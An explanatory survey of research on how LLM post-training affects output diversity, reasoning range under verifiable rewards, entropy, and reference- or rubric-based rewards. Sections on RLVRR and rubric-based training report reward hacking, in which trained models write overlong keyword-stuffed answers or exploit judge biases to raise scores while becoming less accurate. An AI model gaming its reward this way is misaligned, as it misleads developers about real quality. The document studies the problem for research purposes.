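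Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. If this is typical, a user who is bored with one chatbot's ideas won't find many new ones by switching to another.

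Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two responses to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a format, so their embeddings will be close even if their ideas differ. They therefore measured the similarity of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. It was typically already 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models.

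This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the *Hivemind* tests, 61% of pairs did, two to three times the share that the new comparison would predict. They also had a language model label 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, and it found a river in 90.2% of them. But they point out that nobody knows whether people's metaphors would be more varied, given that writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to crowdsource human responses but gave up on the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

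These results also don't include base models, so they can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or text from other models may explain the overlap between models, but say they don't know which is responsible.

*Artificial Hivemind* offers some evidence about the scoring that post-training relies on. It compares scores from language models, reward models and model-based judges with 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each item. The automatic scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about responses of similar overall quality. In those cases a question has several good answers, so the reward seems least reliable where a developer would most want it to treat the alternatives equally. This doesn't show that the errors favour familiar answers.

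The study comparing language models with web search has the same limitation. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes how Dustin Wright and colleagues tested 27 language models on 155 topics, from K-pop to the Falklands War. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, using wording based on real users' questions, and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Every model gave less varied information than a simple Google search. The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, was at least 18.7% less varied than Google.

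This is useful evidence about what people might lose when they stop using a search engine, but weak evidence about training, because search results contain pages by many authors and a single model might struggle to match them however its developer had trained it. GPT-5 also came first even though OpenAI had put it through extensive post-training, so post-training evidently doesn't determine a model's rank on its own.

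### Base models against their trained versions

A stronger design compares a base model with a trained version of the same model. West and Potts (2025) did this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using tasks where predictability is a handicap. They asked models to pick random numbers, play games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and write poems. The trained models were worse than their base versions at picking random numbers, strongly favoring 7, and were almost completely predictable in some game positions. They also wrote more pleasant but less original poems.

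These results support the claim that post-training makes models worse at some open-ended tasks, as well as less varied. An opponent who knows that a model nearly always plays rock can beat it nearly every time, so the lack of variety hurts the model's performance. But few people use language models to play games like this, and predictability doesn't hurt performance in this way on most requests. The comparison also treats post-training as a whole, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

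Padmakumar and He used a similar comparison to study people's writing in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). Participants wrote argumentative essays with help from GPT-3, a base model, with help from the RLHF-trained InstructGPT, or without help. Essays by different people were more alike when they had used InstructGPT, and wording and content varied less overall. Writing with GPT-3 did not significantly reduce variety.

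The GPT-3 group makes this study more informative than a comparison between people with and without a chatbot. If accepting suggestions from any model were enough to make essays alike, that group should have shown the effect too. The participants' own sentences remained as varied as before, and the reduction came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed. So the study shows that post-training affected the finished essays through the model's suggestions, but it doesn't show that the writers themselves began to think alike. The experiment was also short and used models that are now very old, and it can't rule out a slower effect on people who use these systems every day.

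### Narrowing before post-training

These comparisons all use the base model's diversity as the starting point. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, asked whether pretraining had already narrowed the range of text. They studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families whose training data are public or can be reconstructed. They had each model continue openings of three to five tokens from the training text, then compared the results with the continuations in the data.

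Most openings appear with only one continuation, so the researchers couldn't measure the variety of continuations for each opening. They instead calculated the entropy of all the pairs of openings and continuations, using similarities between texts as the Vendi score does, then subtracted the entropy of the openings alone. The difference measures the variety that the openings don't explain, which the table expresses as an effective number of distinct continuations.

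| Model family | Training text | Sampling from the model's own probabilities | Always choosing the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Even with ordinary sampling, Pythia's and GPT-Neo's continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the text the models had learned from. Both are base models, so post-training can't be the reason. Wu and Farnia found similar gaps in image generators, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to language.

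The direction of the gap is a little surprising. Pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to text in the data, so one might expect an imperfect model to spread its probability too widely rather than too narrowly. A model could do this and still show the gap, because the score used here depends on how similar the sampled texts are and not directly on the model's probabilities.

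The 8% to 12% can't be compared directly with Olmo 3's 62% to work out how much each stage of training contributes to the loss of diversity. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, and a model can complete a phrase in many ways while telling the same story every time. Still, the result means that a base model is not a perfect stand-in for human writing, so a study that finds little difference between a base model and its trained version has not shown that the trained version is as varied as people are.

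Fortier and colleagues give stronger evidence that pretraining contributes to the loss of diversity. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had produced varied metaphors about time when given the opening of a sentence to complete. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, so that it looked like the start of a chatbot's reply, 87% of the metaphors were rivers. Under the same conditions, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The added words made the models respond much like finished chatbots, even though they had received no post-training.

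Time was again an extreme case. For nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, the most common image made up 16% to 56% of the metaphors, depending on the model. The most common image sometimes changed after post-training, so the base model's preferences don't fully determine what the finished model will say.

The friendly words may have worked partly because some base models had already learned from the output of other developers' post-trained models. Recent pretraining data can include chatbot conversations, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this is one reason Qwen3 converged so easily. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot replies could have learned their common metaphors along with their tone. This can't explain the results for Pythia and GPT-Neo, whose training text dates from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots of this kind were in wide use.

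Many of a model's favourite answers therefore seem to come from pretraining, while post-training makes the model give them by default. Post-training is still responsible for much of the repetition users see, since the Llama base model wrote varied metaphors when it simply continued a sentence. But changing only the rewards would leave those favourites in place, and SFT could make them the default before any reward training began.

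## Checked answers and the range of problems a model can solve

Researchers disagree about whether a model's solutions to mathematics problems come mostly from pretraining. Some think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already find. Others think it can teach a model to solve problems that were beyond the base model. Since a base model gives every possible text some probability, a problem counts as beyond it if it wouldn't find a solution in any realistic number of tries.

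### How a base model can overtake its trained version

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per try of solving each of 80 problems, and no chance of solving another 20. After RLVR, the model solves 60 of the 100 problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. The share of problems that each model solves at least once in k tries is

Base model: 80% × (1 − 0.95^k)

Trained model: 60% × (1 − 0.1^k)

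| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 27 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 79.5% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can generate 100 answers and recognise a right one, for example by running a program's tests.

A base model's lead at 100 tries doesn't prove that the trained model can no longer solve the other problems. If the trained model still had a 0.1% chance per try of solving each of the 20 problems that only the base model solved, it would score 62% at 100 tries and 73% at 1,000.

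Training could make problems that the model rarely solves harder for it, although the checker rewards every right answer equally. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, all eight responses in a GRPO group will be wrong 66% of the time, in which case the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that the model uses for every problem.

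### Crossings in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models on one try, but the base models did better with enough tries. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions trained with GRPO. They drew 128 responses per problem on most of the six benchmarks, and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

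The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's accuracy on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. It scored much higher on those problems than on new ones, which suggests overfitting. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems rather than from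 RLVR itself.

Yue and colleagues also overstate how consistently base models overtake trained ones. They write that it happens on every benchmark, but in their own comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries on MATH500, and three were also ahead on the new Omni-MATH problems. These leads were at most 1.2 points.

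When the trained models did fall behind, they had mostly stopped solving some problems without starting to solve others. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the model solved one new problem after training but no longer solved four others. The programming model had already been instruction-tuned before this training, so the comparison isolates only the last stage. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same imbalance across the benchmarks it examined.

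Yue and colleagues go further and claim that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base model. Their direct evidence is that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's responses. But this test used only 16 responses to each of two problems, which is too few to support a claim about all reasoning.

Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, was more successful at expanding the range of problems a model can solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. But imitating two teachers removed most of Olmo 3's diversity, so a model's responses can become more alike while it learns to solve more problems.

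### Right answers from bad reasoning

The main objection to these results is that a right answer may be luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of them. Language models don't guess at random, but a base model given a thousand tries has many chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

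Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had given at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had done so for five of six problems and the trained model for four. They also found crossings in programming, where, they point out, a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

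However, one of the two base-model solutions that they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. In its final calculation, the model uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. A lenient marker might accept the solution because its method is sound, but the example shows how easily people can miss errors in this kind of check.

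*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both the right answer and a correct chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is especially useful because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

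The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

The measure also depends on using a model to judge solutions. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to check each solution several times, and found that the trained model still scored highly when every check had to agree. But DeepSeek-R1 had been through RLVR, so the judge may be biased toward the way such models set out their work. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model as judge is a key limitation.

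They also offer a theorem about why rewarding the final answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's responses reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reason badly and reach it 5% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, sound responses earn an average reward of 0.9 and unsound ones 0.05, compared with 0.135 for the whole group. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

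In this example, though, a third of the right answers come from bad reasoning, and those responses earn the same reward as sound ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually got nearly every easy training question right, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) raises the related concern that even when the answer is right, the written reasoning may not be enough to lead another model to it, or may have had little to do with how the model reached it.

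The theorem shows how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some. That is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, so the theorem doesn't settle whether RLVR can teach new solutions either. CoT-Pass@K challenges their view more seriously, because it suggests that base models reach the right answer only through unsound reasoning on many of the competition problems they appear to solve at large k. It largely doesn't affect their programming results.

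### Longer training and combining skills

Another response is that researchers stopped training too early. The best-known example is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, by Liu and colleagues (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu's team argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team blamed earlier negative results on short training runs within a single subject, such as mathematics. They add that the team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

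In Yue and colleagues' longest run, more training reduced the range of problems their model could solve, which seems to contradict ProRL. But that run repeatedly used the same 2,000 mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence about long training on a wide mixture of tasks. Wen and colleagues report that AceReason-Nemotron, a separate 2025 project, found gains in pass@k up to 1,024 tries. The trained model kept its lead over the starting model on a recent set of programming problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely to explain either model's score.

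Several studies from 2026 examine when training could extend a model's abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can make a model better at small tasks it can already sometimes do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will complete the chain about once in 170,000 tries, so in practice the full solution is beyond it. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the chain 35% of the time.

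On this account, a model acquires new skills by becoming more reliable at the ones it has, and the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same process at different scales. But the training has to include problems short enough to earn some reward, because a model that practised only on the ten-step problem would almost never produce a right answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues for curriculum training, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

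*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices among simple tasks and analyzes mathematically when a reward for the final answer makes the right choice at each step more likely. This depends on whether a correct choice raises the model's chance of eventual success, given how it will handle the remaining steps. If the base model usually makes mistakes later on, the reward does little to reinforce a correct early choice. The paper proves that RLVR can then fail to learn even very simple combinations of tasks. Both sides' experimental results could therefore be correct for the models they tested.

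There is also evidence that some of the apparent gain comes from starting the base model's response in the right way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which giving the Qwen3 base model a short opening such as "Alright" recovered much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Similarly, Fortier and colleagues found that a friendly opening was enough to make base models write a chatbot's usual metaphors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* itself attributes the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

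### Why entropy falls

During RLVR, a model usually becomes more certain about which token comes next. Researchers track this with token entropy, which *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) defines as

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v at that point in the text and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and three have 1% each, it is 0.17.

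According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues (2025) showed that entropy falls when training rewards tokens that the model already considered likely. Suppose that, halfway through a solution, the model writes "so" 80% of the time and "but" 20% of the time, an entropy of 0.50. If responses that continue with "so" do better, training might move the split to 90/10, and entropy would drop to 0.33. If responses that continue with "but" do better, the split might move to 70/30, and entropy would rise to 0.61. A reasonably capable model is more often right when it follows its most likely tokens, so entropy tends to fall.

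Some of this fall is harmless or even useful. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* trained models to reduce their entropy, without a checker or reference answers, and their reasoning improved. So a model can become more accurate by putting more probability on the outputs it was already most likely to produce. This supports the view that part of RLVR's benefit comes from the same kind of sharpening.

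The harm depends on where the model loses its uncertainty. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". It was also high when models checked or corrected their work, and when they tried rarely used solutions. If the model always makes the same choice at these points, further attempts will mostly repeat the first. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a severe fall in entropy to poor calibration, where the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

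Lower entropy doesn't fully explain why trained models solve fewer problems than their base models over many tries. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, from 0.22 to 0.47 on AMC 2023. The trained model did slightly better with many tries but still fell short of the base model. Wu and colleagues found that in some models, token entropy rose after training while the final answers became more concentrated. A model can vary how it words a solution and still reach the same answer every time, so training methods that simply reward entropy may not make its answers more varied.

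### Open mathematical problems

Yue and Wen's experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. Since then, much stronger systems have solved problems that no person had solved. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

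Individual successes like this are hard to interpret when companies don't report their failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a more systematic measure, using 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it gets no credit for guessing the right answer.

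Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which used larger budgets and varied the setup. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once:

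| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. The model's successes on problems 1, 548 and 571 show that a single try can understate what a system can do, even on research problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single OpenAI release.

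That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributed the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript that also affected the other two, and reported that the company revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported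 that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof is strong evidence only for the exact statement in the code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. This kind of mismatch is less likely in Epoch's benchmark because the researchers fixed the Lean statements before the models began. Its few solutions are therefore better evidence, per result, than the hundreds of manuscripts.

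Even a few valid proofs refute the claim that training on known answers prevents a model from finding new ones. They don't refute Yue and colleagues' narrower claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base model could find. A base model might solve an open problem once in a million tries, and RLVR might make that solution common enough for someone to see it.

Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A proof that combines known techniques in an unfamiliar way would fit the argument that RLVR builds long solutions from skills the base model already had.

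The companies have not published how they trained these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much RLVR contributed. Pretraining on more mathematics, SFT on expert proofs and better search could all have helped. Epoch's setup also let the models use software, test their work in Lean and revise it for up to three days, whereas the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments had to produce each answer in one pass. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools and budget and count how many of the same problems it solved.

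## Using verifiers, reference texts and rubrics for open-ended work

If training on checked answers made a model worse at writing stories and giving advice, developers would have to trade open-ended quality for mathematical skill. They would also need another way to score requests that have no checkable answer. Several methods now score open-ended text by comparing it with a reference response or a written list of criteria.

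### Whether training on checked answers does harm

Most comparisons between verifiers and reward models change the prompts as well as the reward, because developers use verifiers on mathematics and reward models on conversation. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Every reinforcement learning run in the table below started from Qwen3-4B-Base and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, with the same optimiser and no KL penalty. The researchers measured open-ended quality on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

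| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics (verifier), half chat (reward model) | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

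Training on mathematics with a verifier raised both open-ended scores well above the base model's, but the improvement then levelled off. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2% after five passes through the prompts, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen, while the chat run's score rose from 42.4% to 45.1% to 61.2%. The verifier run therefore didn't damage the base model, but it improved it less than other training could have.

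Some of the base model's gain from mathematics training probably came from learning to finish an answer. It hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts before the training and 3.2% after. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests properly. Training on mathematics with a verifier barely changed its scores, from 20.8% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%.

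Jiang, Wang and colleagues at Huawei and City University of Hong Kong found the same pattern in a different base model, Qwen2.5-3B (*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, 2026). Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the model's average score on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on open-ended prompts with the team's own reward, described in the next part of this section, raised it to 31.1.

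There are some signs that training with a verifier can harm a model that has already learned to chat. Yin and colleagues trained their finished chat model further on mathematics with a verifier, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed (79.4% before, 80.2% after). When they instead used a verifier on questions from many subjects, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell only to 60.4%, so the narrow range of prompts may have mattered more than the verifier.

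The two mixed runs in the table differ mainly in how the researchers scored the mathematics half. The run that used a verifier there scored 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 54.0% for the run that used the reward model, again with almost no difference on Arena-Hard. Repeating the higher-scoring run with a different random seed gave 52.5%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But in the run with the verifier, the researchers also divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two kinds of reward closer in scale, and this may have changed how much the chat prompts influenced training.

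In this experiment, SFT did clearer harm than training with the verifier. SFT on 5,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 12.6% and its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%. SFT doesn't always lower scores, though. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 responses written by GPT-4o-mini and raised their open-ended average from 9.6 to 26.7, so the quality of the demonstrations evidently matters a great deal.

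Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to score open-ended responses, and it may share some of the reward model's biases, including its bias toward familiar text. They therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. The chat run still came first on AlpacaEval 2, but its lead over the run on mathematics with a verifier shrank from 31 points to 13 (21.9% against 8.9%). The researchers didn't measure the diversity of open-ended responses, so the chat model could have scored its 61.2% by giving everyone the same well-liked answers.

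### Scoring text by its resemblance to a reference

A reward model needs many human or model preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. A developer who wants something closer to a verifier can collect a good response to each open-ended prompt and reward outputs that resemble it. How the developer measures resemblance determines how much reward a good answer gets when it isn't in the reference.

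The crudest choice is word overlap. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of a response's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. It can score a good response with a different idea below a bad one that repeats the reference's idea. For example, if the reference is "Time is a river that carries us all downstream", the response "Time is a thief that robs us all of youth" shares 60% of its words and a third of its two-word phrases with it, and apart from "time", the shared words are common ones like "is" and "that". The nonsensical "Time is a river that carries a river downstream" shares 78% of its words and 63% of its two-word phrases.

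Another method, RLPR, has the model write some reasoning, then bases the reward on the probability the model assigns to the words of the reference. It doesn't score the model's own metaphor. If the reasoning leads towards a thief, the river reference becomes less probable and the reward falls, however good the thief metaphor would have been. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind used references of about ten words, and questions with such short references are more likely to have one right answer.

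Their own method, RLVRR, rewards the response for containing the reference's main points. A language model reads each reference and lists the key points that any answer must address. For each point it then picks out keywords of one or two words, which together make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the model's response and compares their order with the order in the reference. The score for each key point is

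length of the longest keyword sequence that both texts contain in the same order ÷ length of the longer keyword list

If the reference's keywords are "river, flows, sea", a response that mentions a river and then the sea scores 2/3. One that mentions the sea before the river scores 1/3, because only one keyword can match in order. A response that says "river" five times before "flows" and "sea" scores 3/7, because the repetition makes its keyword list longer. The content score is the average over all key points. Short programs produce a second score by checking features such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

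The order and length rules are essential. When Jiang and colleagues counted only how many of the keywords appeared, the model learned to write extremely long responses that were likely to include them all, and its average score on the open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. This is **reward hacking**, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended prompts | Prompts | Average of five benchmarks |
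|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 9.6 |
| Random rewards | 10,000 | 11.0 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 10,000 | 23.8 |
| SFT on the references | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 10,000 | 27.5 |
| Rubric with a model as judge | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| SFT on the references | 100,000 | 30.5 |
| Key points and style (RLVRR) | 10,000 | 31.1 |

RLVRR beat SFT on ten times as much data by 0.6 points here and by 1.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, a lead that Jiang and colleagues call substantial. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the smaller model scored higher with SFT on 100,000 examples (25.1%) than with RLVRR (23.7%). Two of the five benchmarks test whether a model follows precise instructions, which most people wouldn't call open-ended quality. The comparison with the reward model is stronger evidence, because both methods used the same amount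 of data.

A metaphor about a thief would score zero for content if all the references were about rivers, so it could earn at most half the total reward, all of it for style. To reduce this penalty, Jiang and colleagues used three references for each prompt and counted the best match for each key point. This helps only if the references contain different ideas. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in their dataset, and three responses from one model will often share a metaphor. Going from one reference to three improved the average by only 0.4 points.

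The researchers expected their reward to leave the model free to choose its own phrasing, and it probably does. However, the model's responses ended up as close in meaning to the references as those of a model trained by imitation. On prompts it hadn't seen in training, their average similarity to the references was 0.78, compared with 0.76 after SFT. To test for lost diversity, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and measured how many phrases they shared. RLVRR scored 24.0 and the reward model 23.9, where lower is more varied. The wording therefore stayed about as varied as under a reward model, but this test wouldn't detect responses that repeat the same idea in different words, such as five paraphrases of the river metaphor.

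### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria, usually a separate list for each prompt. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

A rubric can give very different answers the same credit. For example, metaphors comparing time to a river, a thief or a sandwich can all meet the criterion "uses a concrete image". But developers often generate rubrics from reference responses, which can turn the reference's choices into requirements. Suppose a rubric generated from the river metaphor gives two points for a concrete image, one for being easy to understand, and one for conveying steady movement. The river scores 4 out of 4 and the thief 3, although the request didn't require steady movement. Whether a good answer unlike the reference gets full credit depends on how specific the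 criteria are.

The judge can also be wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's biases (such as favouring long answers) and random noise. It defines reward hacking as training that raises the part of the score due to bias. GRPO compares each response with others in its group, so a bias that adds the same amount to every response does no harm, but training exploits biases that favour some responses over others.

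Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how much this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a more accurate one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it.

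With the weaker judge, the share of wrong marks rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the better judge, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both judges made similar mistakes. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In most of the rest, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

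A better judge fixes only the errors in applying the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical model before and after training with the better judge. The three strong models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

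The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. About 90% of their total weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Listing what a good answer might include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

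These figures are correlations, and language models made the final comparisons with and without the rubric. Human experts had checked the strong models' judgments only on individual criteria, where the models agreed with them about as well as experts agree with one another. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because the same models' overall judgments reversed when the rubric was removed. It also suggests how rubrics could narrow open-ended answers. A response that develops one unusual idea well will miss most items on a long rubric, so the safest strategy is to cover every item briefly.

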